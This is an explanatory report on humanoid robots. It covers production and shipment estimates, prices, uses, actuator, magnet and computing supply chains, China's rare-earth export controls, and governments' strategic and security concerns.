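# Humanoid robots: supply chains, national strategies, security and safety standards

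## What is a humanoid robot, and why do governments compete over it?

A humanoid robot is a mobile robot shaped roughly like a person, usually with two arms and either two legs or a wheeled base. Engineers have built them for decades, but worldwide sales passed ten thousand a year only in 2025. Chinese companies make most of them, with parts that also come from Japan, Europe and the United States. Several governments now treat the robots as strategic goods, which affects who may sell them, where, and under what rules.

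Humanoids are the best-known form of embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a machine. Chinese policymakers call it embodied intelligence. It also includes machines that aren't humanoid, such as self-driving cars.

Most working robots are not humanoid. Industrial arms are bolted to the factory floor and repeat one task, such as welding or sorting, with great precision. Wheeled warehouse robots carry goods across flat floors and usually have no arms. Four-legged robots, often called robot dogs, can climb stairs and cross rough ground but seldom have hands. The case for a human shape is that doors, stairs, shelves and tools already suit human bodies, so a humanoid could in principle take over a job without anyone rebuilding the workplace.

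In practice, people use the word "humanoid" loosely. *Embodied AI*, a report from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, applies it to a six-armed machine in a washing-machine plant. Market researchers also include robots on wheels.

A typical humanoid has seven subsystems. Actuators move the joints, and each normally combines a motor, sensors, a drive circuit and either a screw or a reducer (a gearbox that trades speed for strength). The hands fit many small actuators into a small space. Cameras, laser rangefinders and force sensors track the surroundings and the robot's own body. A battery powers the robot and limits how long it can work. An onboard computer runs a learned control model, which turns sensor readings into movement. Many developers now favour vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a plain-language instruction into motor commands.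 A network link carries software updates, remote commands and telemetry, which is data about the robot's state or surroundings sent to its maker or another server.

### How many there are, and who makes them

China produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total, according to MERICS. It makes far more industrial robots. The same report puts their annual production at 556,000, about 43 times as many, though that figure comes from an August 2025 newspaper article and so cannot be a full count for 2025.

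Many news stories give China's share as 85% instead. The number comes from Barclays' *Equity Gilt Study 2026* (2026), which credited China with 85% of humanoid *deployments* in 2025. Deployment means putting a robot to use, so a country that exports robots will have a smaller share of the world's deployments than of its production. Journalists dropped this distinction. The Associated Press story *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* (Chan, 2026) cited Barclays for the share of robots made in China, and CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* gave roughly 85% as China's market share.

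Chinese companies shipped 95% of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, but Chinese customers bought about 78%, according to data from the market research firm IDC reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026).

The world total is also uncertain. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments (TechNode, *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says*, 2026), while IDC counted nearly 18,000 (Tarre, *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025*, 2026). Counterpoint counted around 16,000 installations, almost 13,000 of them in China (Tom's Hardware, *Robotics and world models are AI's next frontier*).

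Shipment estimates have not converged as the market has grown in 2026. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100 units worldwide, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese vendors alone shipped over 30,000. IDC's figure is nearly 25,000. Different definitions of a humanoid probably explain part of the variation. Company reporting may explain another part, since Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) warns that many estimates rely on the makers' own figures.

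All the counts agree on who leads. The table's 2025 numbers come from Omdia, and the half-year numbers come from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The third-quarter shares are Counterpoint's, as reported by Modern Robotics & A.I. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Maker | Units, 2025 | Units, January to June 2026 | Share, July to September 2026 |
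|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot (Shanghai) | 5,168 | about 9,700 | 28.8% |
| Unitree (Hangzhou) | 4,200 | more than 7,000 | 26.1% |
| UBTech (Shenzhen) | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 19.8% |
| Galbot | – | more than 1,100 | 5.0% |
| Booster Robotics | – | – | 5.3% |
| Leju Robotics | – | 650 | – |
| World total | about 13,000 | more than 22,000 | more than 16,000 units |

The table's order for the top two is uncertain. Unitree reports in its prospectus that it sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025, which would put it just ahead of AgiBot. UBTech's 19.8% share of 16,000 robots is roughly 3,200 in three months, up from about 1,000 in the previous six. American makers are far behind. Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred robots or fewer in 2025, by Omdia's count.

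Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoid robots to ship in 2026. Over 38,000 shipped in the first nine months, so the industry can reach that total even if the fourth quarter is weaker than the third.

### What they cost

MERICS puts the Unitree G1 at about €11,650, the Tesla Optimus at about €25,800 and the Atlas, from the American company Boston Dynamics, at €120,000 or more. It calls the three models comparable, but they are not very similar, and the three figures are different kinds of price.

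Only the G1 has a list price that customers can pay, $13,500 before tax and shipping. The Optimus figure falls within the $20,000 to $30,000 range that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has given for the robot, which was not yet in full production in January 2026 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*). For the Atlas, MERICS relied on a review on a robotics blog. The G1 is also small, and robots of its class are used mostly in laboratories, in classrooms and on stage. Full-size Chinese robots cost more. Chan reported that EngineAI, a Shenzhen startup, charges 180,000 yuan ($26,600) for its basic model and that Matrix Robotics in Shanghai asks around $99,000 for its flagship.

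Even so, IDC's worldwide average price fell from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year. That is probably still too high for factory work. The Chinese broker Guotai Securities calculated that a humanoid pays for itself at 160,000 yuan, or two years' pay for a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. MERICS puts the average price range for industrial humanoids in China at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan.

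### What they do

Few humanoids yet do work that an employer would otherwise pay a person to do. In IDC's data for the first half of 2026, laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres took about 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Counterpoint's figures are similar, although it categorises uses differently. Entertainment, research and "data production" made up more than 60%, service and guidance 19%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. Manufacturing made up 13%, or fewer than 3,000 of 22,000 robots worldwide.

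Data production means running robots through tasks to record examples for training control models. Much of the current demand therefore comes from the effort to make humanoids useful later. The Chinese state is another large customer. Orders placed in China in 2025 totaled more than 2 billion yuan, and many came from state-owned enterprises, according to Morgan Stanley figures that Chan cites.

Commercial use is growing from this low base. Shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), an article on AgiBot's sales, describes more than 300 robots that perform and lead tours at a theme park in Hengqin, and 100 that guide shoppers in ASDA stores. In factories, humanoids typically carry loads, sort parts and do simple inspections. Home use is at an earlier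 stage. Chan describes a Beijing cleaning service whose robot can sort shoes, fold clothes and change rubbish bags, but a human cleaner accompanies it. Videos of kickboxing and dancing robots are a poor guide to ability because the robots are mostly following a pre-programmed routine or a remote operator.

The founder of UBTech, which specialises in factory humanoids, said that those in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". MERICS quotes the remark without citing a task or test, so it is best treated as an informed guess from someone with no motive to understate the product's performance. No later published measurement seems to have replaced it. AgiBot's wheeled G2 now works on a tablet inspection line at the electronics maker Longcheer, where it reportedly keeps up with the factory's pace, but the report gives no hourly output or error rate to compare with a person's.

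If the estimate is right, a robot that produces half a worker's output in the same hours is worth 80,000 yuan over two years, not the 160,000 Guotai calculated. Longer shifts would make up some of the difference, which is one reason battery life and reliability matter so much to buyers.

### Why governments care

Governments and their advisers give four reasons for caring about an industry this small: labour shortages, industrial leadership, military use, and the risk that a foreign-made robot leaks data or is controlled from abroad.

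The labour argument is strongest in China, where the workforce is shrinking. Barclays estimates that robots could fill up to 60% of the resulting gap by 2035. The Next Web's *Barclays says humanoid robots can offset 60% of China’s 37M worker shortfall* puts the gap at 37 million workers, so 60% would be about 22 million. IDC forecasts worldwide shipments of a little over 750,000 humanoids by 2030. At that yearly rate, replacing 22 million workers would take almost thirty years, even if every robot went to China and did a full person's work. The Barclays estimate therefore requires either much faster growth in the 2030s or many robots of other kinds. There is also a worry that robots will take jobs people still want. MERICS points to youth unemployment of around 17% in China and to nearly 300 million migrant workers, most of them in precarious jobs.

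China and its competitors share one motive, industrial leadership. According to *Embodied AI*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), Beijing believes that dominance in AI will come from systems that can operate on their own in the physical world. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 lists embodied AI as a priority. European analysts fear a repeat of electric cars, where state-backed Chinese firms learned to build cheaply, then built well, and then exported. MERICS describes a possible future in which German and Japanese components go into Chinese robots, which then make the cars that Germany and Japan used to sell. In the United States, the Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap* argues that Beijing has moved from funding the supply of robots to organising demand for them, and that America risks losing the race as a result.

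Governments investing in humanoid robots are acting on expectations of a much larger market. RBC Capital Markets projects a market of $9 trillion by 2050, while worldwide humanoid sales brought in about $740 million in the first half of 2026. In *China makes AI-powered robots core of national strategy*, the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, rules out mass adoption in factories or homes in the near and medium term. Investing early can still be rational, because a country that waits for proof of demand may find that the suppliers and trained engineers are already elsewhere.

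Military use is more distant still. Today's humanoids are fragile and need orderly surroundings, so their value in combat is mostly hypothetical for now. But China has long supported military robotics, and its policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian technology to defence needs, makes it hard for robot companies to avoid military work even when they want to. The US House of Representatives responded in July 2026 by passing a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to China, Russia or Iran (Chen, 2026, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*).

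The worry about data and control applies to robots already on sale. A humanoid carries cameras through private rooms and workplaces, stays connected to a network, and can move things. In July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission cited such risks when it banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids and robot dogs. A White House task force had concluded that these robots could create "a cybersecurity risk that threatens the security of critical infrastructure".

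### Laws, standards and certificates

That import ban is a law in the broad sense of a binding rule that a public authority can enforce. A voluntary standard is a technical document from a standards body that sets out requirements and tests, such as how quickly a robot must stop when a person comes too close. Companies follow it by choice, unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory. A certificate is a statement, usually from a testing organisation, that a particular product met a particular standard or rule. It applies to the version that the testers examined, and a later software update may change the behaviour they tested. A country may ban the sale of a certified robot or allow the sale of one without a certificate.

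Rules for humanoids also deal with two kinds of harm. Safety rules cover accidents, such as a robot losing its balance when a joint fails and falling on someone nearby, while cybersecurity rules cover misuse, such as an intruder copying the camera feed or taking over the controls. The two overlap when an intruder uses the robot to injure someone, but engineers test for them differently. A safety engineer can estimate how often a part will fail and add a backup, whereas an attacker looks for a weakness the designers missed and can use it on every robot of the same model at once.

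## Which parts are hard to make, and who makes them?

Actuators are the most expensive of a humanoid's seven subsystems and among the hardest to buy in quantity. McKinsey's April 2026 article *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that they account for 40 to 60% of a maker's spending on parts. McKinsey sees a low risk of shortages in motors, cameras and battery cells, because factories already produce them in bulk for cars and electronics. It is more worried about precision gears, roller screws, magnets and force sensors. Few firms make these to the standard a robot needs, and those firms have little reason to build new production lines while humanoid orders remain small. Small orders also keep prices high, which discourages further orders.

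Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body, according to *Race to Infinite Labor*, a 2026 report by the investment bank William Blair. Half are rotary actuators, which turn a joint directly, and half are linear actuators, which bend a joint by lengthening and shortening. The hands of the third-generation robot add 50 more.

### Inside an actuator

Every actuator starts with a motor, which is the easy part to make because electric cars use the same kinds. Current in a fixed ring of coils creates a magnetic field that turns a rotor lined with permanent magnets. More current gives more torque, or turning force, but the heat in the coils rises with the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. Robot makers often buy a "frameless" motor, which is only the coils and the rotor. According to *Robotics Motor Families*, an online engineering reference, they then add a housing,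 a bearing, an encoder, a brake and usually a gearbox.

The magnets are harder to replace. Strong, compact motors need neodymium-iron-boron magnets, often with a little dysprosium and terbium to stop them weakening when hot. Producers have to separate rare-earth metals that are chemically very similar, grind the alloy to powder, align the powder in a magnetic field and fuse it with heat. By William Blair's figures, China does 70% of the mining, 90% of the separation and 93% of the magnet production, and it has used export licences to control who gets some of these materials. A humanoid needs 2 to 3.5 kg of magnets. Counterpoint expects 50,000 robots to ship in 2026, which would use at most 175 tonnes. A million robots a year would need 2,000 to 3,500 tonnes, and their makers would be bidding against carmakers for the magnets.

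A motor small enough to fit inside an elbow spins fast but produces little torque (turning force). Engineers can leave out the gearbox, which removes backlash (the play between gear teeth) and makes the joint more responsive. But the motor must then produce all the torque itself, as Kollmorgen's *Optimizing Robotic Arm Actuators* explains, and that makes heat a bigger problem. Most humanoid joints therefore use a reducer, a gearbox that lets the motor turn many times for each turn of the joint. This multiplies the torque by the same ratio, minus friction losses.

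The harmonic reducer, or strain-wave gear, provides a large gear reduction in a small space. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup with teeth on its outer wall. The plug stretches the cup so that its teeth mesh with a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. The cup has two fewer teeth than the ring, so each turn of the plug moves the cup back by two teeth. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. Many teeth engage at once, so the gear has almost no backlash.

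The thin cup also makes these gears difficult to manufacture. Its rim flexes twice per motor turn, or 6,000 times a minute at 3,000 revolutions per minute, and a small flaw in the steel or the tooth shape can grow into a crack. A vendor's catalogue, Eriksen's *Product Categries*, lists fatigue, limited load capacity and poor impact resistance as the drawbacks of harmonic actuators. Suppliers can't expand as quickly as electronics firms because each new production line needs special tooling, precise measuring equipment and a long qualification period.

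Harmonic Drive Systems, a Japanese company, controls 80% of the market for the precision gears it produces, according to *Physical AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (VerWey, 2026). The group also manufactures in Peabody, Massachusetts, where its American company makes most of the products it sells, according to the company's profile in Machine Design.

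Planetary reducers are simpler. A central gear drives several others, which roll around inside a toothed ring. If the ring is fixed, the ratio is the ring's teeth divided by the central gear's teeth, plus one, so a 100-tooth ring and a 20-tooth central gear give 6 to 1. Four-legged robots often use ratios of 6 to 9. At such low ratios a leg can yield when the foot hits the ground, instead of passing the whole shock into the gears. Planetary units are stiff and last a long time, but they are bulkier and noisier than harmonic ones and have some backlash.

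In a cycloidal reducer, an off-centre cam rolls a lobed disc around inside a ring of pins. The load spreads over many pins, so the gearbox tolerates shocks well. Industrial robots already use many cycloidal reducers, and McKinsey considers them easier to scale up than harmonic gears. Japan's Nabtesco is the best-known maker.

Linear actuators use a screw to turn rotation into straight-line motion. In a planetary roller screw, a set of small threaded rollers sits between a threaded shaft and a nut and carries the load. A ball screw uses steel balls instead. Each ball touches the thread at a point, whereas a roller touches it at many places along its length, so a roller screw can carry more load than a ball screw of the same size.

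A roller screw's force is 2π × efficiency × torque ÷ the distance travelled per turn. For example, a hypothetical motor that applies 2 newton-metres to a screw with 5 mm of travel per turn and 80% efficiency would produce about 2,000 newtons, enough to hold up 200 kg. Optimus uses roller screws in weight-bearing joints such as knees and ankles.

The threads on a roller screw's shaft, rollers and nut must match almost perfectly, or a few rollers will carry most of the load and wear out. McKinsey rates roller screws as a more acute risk than harmonic gears, with long lead times and few substitutes. It lists Sweden's SKF and unspecified Asian firms as suppliers. VerWey cites financial analysts who identified only three kinds of humanoid part that industry can't yet mass-produce: planetary roller screws, six-axis torque sensors and tactile sensors.

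Ball screws have a larger market, but a few firms lead at the top end. MERICS reports that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK provide 90% of the special ball screws used for precise positioning in robotics. The figure comes from a Chinese fund manager's article of August 2025, so it is better evidence of which firms lead than of their exact share. It also doesn't cover roller screws.

Tesla's plans show how much the supply of linear actuators would have to grow. Counterpoint Research's *Tesla to Leverage EV Experience and Chinese Partners to Ace Humanoids Market* describes a plan to make 20,000 Optimus robots a week. Each robot uses 14 linear actuators, so Tesla would need about 14.5 million a year. In 2025, it shipped hundreds of the robots at most.

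The remaining parts hold the joint steady and measure what it is doing. A crossed-roller bearing supports the output. Its rollers alternate in direction, so one thin ring resists tilting as well as weight. An encoder measures the joint's angle. *Harmonic Drive LLC Introduces SHA-CG Actuators*, a product notice in RoboticsTomorrow (2014), describes a machine-tool actuator that, like many robot joints, combines these two parts with a strain-wave gear and a brushless motor. Its positional accuracy is better than one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, so at the end of a 70 cm arm this joint would add an error of less than about a fifth of a millimetre.

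A torque sensor measures how hard a joint is pushing, usually by detecting a slight bend in a piece of metal. Six-axis versions, often fitted at wrists and ankles, measure force in three directions and twisting about three axes. Technicians must calibrate them carefully, and the process is hard to automate. Cars and phones use few such sensors, so robot makers can't rely on parts already being made in volume for another industry. ATI Industrial Automation in the United States and OnRobot in Denmark are among the few suppliers.

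China's share of world capacity varies widely between these parts, as figures from McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* show. A dash means the country is counted under "rest of the world".

| Part | China | Japan | Germany | South Korea | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets in motors | 90% | 3% | – | – | 3% | 4% |
| Precision bearings | 40% | 25% | 20% | – | – | 15% |
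| Encoders and position sensors | 40% | 30% | 15% | – | – | 15% |
| Drive circuits and power electronics | 30% | 20% | – | 15% | – | 35% |

An American or European robot maker could find bearings, encoders and circuits outside China, though perhaps at a higher price. Magnets are the exception.

### Hands, batteries and cameras

Hands are expensive because they need many small actuators. Counterpoint estimates that the third-generation Optimus costs more than $60,000 to build, and that its hands, with 22 independent movements, account for nearly 20% of the parts bill. The pair therefore costs roughly $12,000, close to the retail price of an entire Unitree G1.

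A hand also needs tactile sensors to feel what it is holding. They measure pressure across a fingertip and must survive constant squeezing and rubbing. Many of the leading designs come from start-ups and research groups, and there is no common standard, so a buyer may have to redesign the hand if the supplier fails. German companies such as SCHUNK are strong in grippers, but a simple gripper is much easier to build than a hand with fingers.

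Batteries are a smaller problem. A typical humanoid carries 2 to 4 kilowatt-hours, compared with 100 in a Tesla Model S, and large manufacturers such as CATL in China, LG Energy Solution and Samsung SDI in South Korea, and Panasonic in Japan already make suitable cells. Weight limits how much energy a robot can carry, so buying more cells doesn't lengthen its short working hours.

Cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, also come from established industries. Sony's cameras are good enough for many robots, and Orbbec, a Chinese firm, makes 3D cameras. Chinese carmakers can reuse sensors they developed for self-driving, but these often need repackaging because they are too bulky or draw too much power for a humanoid. Some designers avoid lidar. Tesla uses only cameras for Optimus, a choice that KrASIA's *From sci-fi to factory floors* traces to the company's work on self-driving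 cars.

### The onboard computer

China's humanoid makers depend most on an American company, Nvidia, for the robot's computer. Nvidia's Jetson modules are compact boards that can run an AI model inside a machine. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first companies to receive the latest version, Jetson Thor, according to MERICS.

Chinese robot makers such as Galbot and Unitree also rely on Nvidia's software. Developers use Isaac Sim to test robots and generate training data in a virtual environment, and Isaac Lab to train control models there by trial and error. Galbot used Isaac Sim to build a dataset of hand grasps, and Unitree uses Isaac Lab to teach its robots complex movements. A company that wanted to drop Nvidia would therefore have to replace its development tools as well as the computing board, then check that the robot still behaved as before. US export controls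 have focused on data-centre chips and largely exempted computing boards for robots, though MERICS warns that this may change as the boards become more powerful.

Nvidia's competitors include Qualcomm, which has launched a processor for humanoids, the Dragonwing IQ10, and is working with Figure AI and the German firm Neura Robotics. Tesla adapted the computer from its cars for its humanoid, an option few other robot makers have.

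The industry has no standard controller with a safety certificate, comparable to the engine control unit in a car. Most makers combine a Jetson board for perception with separate controllers for the joints, and write their own software to connect them. That software often has to coordinate 20 to 40 actuators a thousand or more times a second, and keep the robot under control if an actuator fails. McKinsey concludes that the bottleneck in computing is integration and certification, since the chips are available.

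### How strong are China's suppliers?

The most quoted measure of China's position is its 63% share of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid components. MERICS takes this figure from *The Humanoid 100*, a list Morgan Stanley published in February 2025. Because it is a share of companies, a small gear maker counts as much as a very large company, and the figure doesn't measure what share of the parts in a robot are Chinese.

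News reports have muddled the 63% figure further. CIW's *China Holds 63% of Global Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* says China's dominance is "most pronounced" in the robot's body, where it has 45%. A country can't have a lower share in its strongest segment than it has overall, so the two percentages must measure different things. Chelsea Sun (2026) reported for TMTPost in May that 56 of the 100 key companies in a newer Morgan Stanley count were Chinese. The newer list concentrates on hardware and uses a different method, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a decline.

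A Chinese industry ranking from the ZY&YR Innovation Hub, also cited by MERICS, grades countries on the quality of key components such as motors, reducers, screws and sensors. Japan receives an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. But American companies receive an A for computing, communication modules and robot hands. Letter grades for entire countries are crude, though this Chinese ranking at least doesn't favor China over Japan.

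Trade between companies is better evidence. William Blair estimates that American humanoid makers buy around 50 to 70% of their actuators and related components from Chinese suppliers. Ningbo Tuopu supplies rotary and linear assemblies, and Zhejiang Sanhua supplies joint modules. Foreign firms also want to sell to China's robot makers. One large automotive supplier signed three humanoid actuator partnerships in five months, including one with Leju, and Bosch's investment arm formed a joint venture with Galbot.

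Chinese firms are catching up fastest in reducers. VerWey names Leaderdrive, HSOAR and ZD Drive as companies gaining market share in China. In June 2026, Morgan Stanley raised its target price for Leaderdrive's shares because it expected the company to gain more of the market, according to China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026). That forecast doesn't show whether Leaderdrive's gears last as long as Japanese ones. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* describes suppliers trying new designs, materials and manufacturing processes to close "the precision gap".

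The speed of this catch-up is difficult to measure. VerWey thinks the common claim that international firms supply 75% of China's robotics components probably overstates their share, because many Chinese suppliers are unlisted and sell only at home, and it is unclear how foreign firms with factories in China are counted. There is much less evidence of progress in roller screws and force sensors than in reducers. In 2026, MERICS found that Chinese robot makers still depended heavily on Europe and Japan for high-end components.

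### What the parts cost, with and without China

Morgan Stanley's bill of materials for the second-generation Optimus puts the parts at about $55,000. The legs and related hardware cost $21,000 and the hands $9,500, according to Miller (2026) in *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus*. The battery costs $300, according to Live in the Future's *Tesla Needs 43 Optimus Robots to Match One Model S Battery*. That leaves roughly $24,000 for the arms, torso, head, sensors, computer and other parts.

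Those figures divide the robot by body part. McKinsey divides a typical humanoid by type of component, and applying its percentages to the same $55,000 total gives a second breakdown.

| Subsystem | Share of parts cost | Cost in a $55,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | $22,000–33,000 |
| Sensors | 10–20% | $5,500–11,000 |
| Computer and control | 10–15% | $5,500–8,250 |
| Structure | 5–10% | $2,750–5,500 |
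| Battery | 5–10% | $2,750–5,500 |

Morgan Stanley's and McKinsey's estimates mostly agree, but they differ sharply on the battery. Tesla's own figure for actuators is about 56% of the parts cost, near the top of McKinsey's range. Morgan Stanley's $300 for the battery works out at $130 per kilowatt-hour, close to what a car battery costs, while even the bottom of McKinsey's range is nine times higher. A small custom pack with its own cooling and electronics probably costs more than $300. Even so, a cheaper battery would barely lower the robot's price, while halving the cost of the actuators would save more than $10,000.

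Neither breakdown describes the typical humanoid on sale. McKinsey estimates that the parts for one robot cost $30,000 to $150,000. That is more than IDC's average selling price for a finished robot, because small Chinese models lower the average.

In another estimate, from 2025, Morgan Stanley put the cost of parts for the second-generation Optimus at about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them, nearly three times as much. The $131,000 should be compared only with the $46,000, because the bank produced the $55,000 figure in a separate exercise. All three are outside estimates of parts costs, not Tesla's accounts, and they exclude development.

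The comparison assumes that substitutes for Chinese parts are very expensive. Suppose that Chinese suppliers provide 55% of the parts by value, a share based loosely on a remark by a Bain & Company partner in Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife-edge of US-China trade relations*. Those parts would account for about $25,000 of the $46,000. If the other parts stayed the same price, their replacements would cost about $110,000, more than four times as much. Even if every part came from China, the replacements would cost almost three times as much.

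Multiples like these are believable for a small order of precision screws or gears, but less so for parts that Japanese, Korean and European factories already make in bulk. The $131,000 is therefore best read as what the parts would cost if a company stopped buying from China before other suppliers had time to expand, so it would be a poor forecast for the 2030s.

The estimate's direction is less doubtful than its size. In Luna Sun's *Tesla can’t make Optimus robot for US$20,000 without China, humanoid experts say*, Chinese industry insiders argued in 2025 that Tesla couldn't reach its price target without Chinese parts. They have an interest in saying so, but American makers' purchases of Chinese parts support their claim. The cost gap also matters under US law, which now uses a 65% domestic content test to decide whether a robot counts as foreign-produced.

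### The machines that make the parts

A country that wants to make its own gears and screws also needs the machines that shape them. Makers harden the steel so that it will last, which leaves it too hard for most ordinary cutting tools to finish accurately. They use grinding machines to give screw threads, bearing surfaces and many gear teeth their final shape, and any error in the grinder carries over to the part.

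The United States used $11.4 billion worth of machine tools in 2025 and imported about half of them ($5.8 billion), according to Michelle Sun's *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (2026). Domestic factories produced $7.0 billion worth and exported $1.4 billion of that. If demand stayed flat, they would have to raise output by 83% to replace all imports.

American firms build everyday lathes and milling machines in volume, but buyers tend to go to Japan, Germany, Austria and Switzerland for the most precise equipment. The average imported machining centre cost about $196,000 in 2024, roughly twice Sun's estimate for a machine from Haas, the largest builder in North America. Sun could not confirm that any American company builds precision grinders, or machines that grind small gear teeth, in volume.

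Grinders accounted for only $0.44 billion of imports in 2025, and the category that includes gear-making machines accounted for another $0.25 billion. These are small sums for a government, so money alone is unlikely to be the obstacle. Imports are also growing quickly. In the first nine months of 2026, they rose by 29.5% for grinders and 76.7% for gear machines, compared with 9.6% for machine tools overall.

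Robots probably explain little of that growth. Aerospace, power generation, munitions and shipbuilding are driving American orders for machine tools, which rose 45% to $5.76 billion over the same nine months. A new American maker of roller screws would have to compete with those industries for equipment. US machine builders can't expand quickly, because they are short of skilled workers and castings, and they import many of their components.

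## How can a country use its control of parts and technology as leverage?

A country that is the main supplier of a part can threaten to stop selling it. The threat gives it leverage only if buyers have few other suppliers, would need a long time to find a substitute, and have too little stock to last until then. The supplying country must also be able to bear its own losses, including customers who never come back.

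Chinese policy researchers use a similar checklist. An analysis by the consultancy Trivium, reposted on the website Personal Learnings, describes their three-part framework for deciding which technologies to control. China must lead the world in a technology that matters to it, other countries must find the technology hard to replace, and controlling it must not harm China too much. In a trial, the researchers identified 63 technologies but lacked the time and data to judge how replaceable each one was or how much controlling it would harm China.

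The table applies the four conditions to three humanoid parts. Its entries are rough judgements based partly on the market shares in the previous section.

| | Magnets | Precision screws | Onboard computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could cut supply | China | Germany and Japan | United States |
| Other suppliers | Very few | Few at the top end | Several |
| Time to substitute | Years | Years | Months to years, mostly for software |
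| Buyers' stocks | Probably small | Unknown | Easy to build up |
| Harm to the supplying country | Small | Large | Moderate |

Magnets come closest to meeting all four conditions. Screws are also hard to replace, but the leading makers are split between Germany and Japan, so the two governments would have to act together. They would also be cutting their own companies off from China, which builds most of the world's humanoids.

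### China's rare-earth controls

In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven rare-earth elements and magnets containing them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which are added to magnets to help them resist heat, but not neodymium and praseodymium, which make up over a quarter of most of these magnets by weight. A robot maker therefore needs a licence for magnets that contain even a small amount of dysprosium or terbium.

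Within weeks, Elon Musk said that a "magnet issue" was affecting production of Tesla's Optimus. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla is impacted by China's export ban on rare earth minerals* reports that Tesla was seeking a licence and that China wanted assurances that the magnets were not for military use. Fortune reported that the wait could last six months or more. Musk had hoped to have thousands of the robots by the end of 2025, but Tesla shipped a few hundred at most. It is unclear how much of that shortfall was due to magnets.

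China announced much wider controls in October 2025. They added five more elements and, for the first time, covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The United States has long claimed similar powers over foreign products that use its chip technology.

Another October measure, *商务部公告2025第62号 公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025) from China's Ministry of Commerce, required exporters to get a licence before sharing technology for mining, separating or recycling rare earths or for making magnets. The rule covered design drawings, process settings and help with assembling, maintaining or repairing a production line. A magnet factory in Europe or America that relied on Chinese engineers would have needed Beijing's permission to keep using them.

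China suspended the October controls for a year as part of a deal between Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On 9 November 2026, the day before the suspension ran out, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) links the extension to negotiations on a broader trade deal. The short deadline lets China bring the controls back quickly if those talks go badly.

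The April 2025 licences were never part of the suspension and still apply. China also still bans the sale of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that this ban stayed in force in November, even as China extended a separate pause on its near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium and some other materials to the United States.

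### How an export licence works

The Chinese exporter applies to the commerce ministry with a declaration naming the foreign end user and the purpose of the goods. Under China's Export Control Law, the end user must promise not to change that purpose or pass the goods to anyone else without permission. The ministry then approves or refuses the sale. MLex's *China's Mofcom seeks feedback on draft regulations on dual-use export licenses* (2025) summarises draft rules from September 2025 that would limit each licence to a single customs declaration. A robot maker that takes monthly deliveries could then need twelve licences a year.

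This licensing system gives China leverage even when it approves every application. Officials learn who is buying, how much and for what, and a slow approval can stop a production line just as a refusal can. They can't easily check how a magnet is used once it is inside a robot abroad, but they can refuse the buyer's next licence. The declaration is especially awkward for a company that sells humanoids to both factories and armed forces, because it would have to keep the magnets for each separate.

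### Are there enough magnets for a million robots?

Annual humanoid sales could plausibly reach a million by the early 2030s. Argus' *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand* reports that market participants project 890,000 by 2030, somewhat above IDC's forecast.

William Blair estimates that each robot contains 2 to 3.5 kg of magnets, while Adamas Intelligence expects about 4 kg in an advanced model (*Humanoid robotics sector accelerates on multiple commercialization fronts in March*). Alden gives a range of 2 to 4.5 kg in *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, an analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, and attributes much of the variation to gearing. Western humanoids tend to use high gear ratios and small motors, which need fewer magnets. Chinese ones often use low ratios and larger motors because their makers can buy magnets cheaply.

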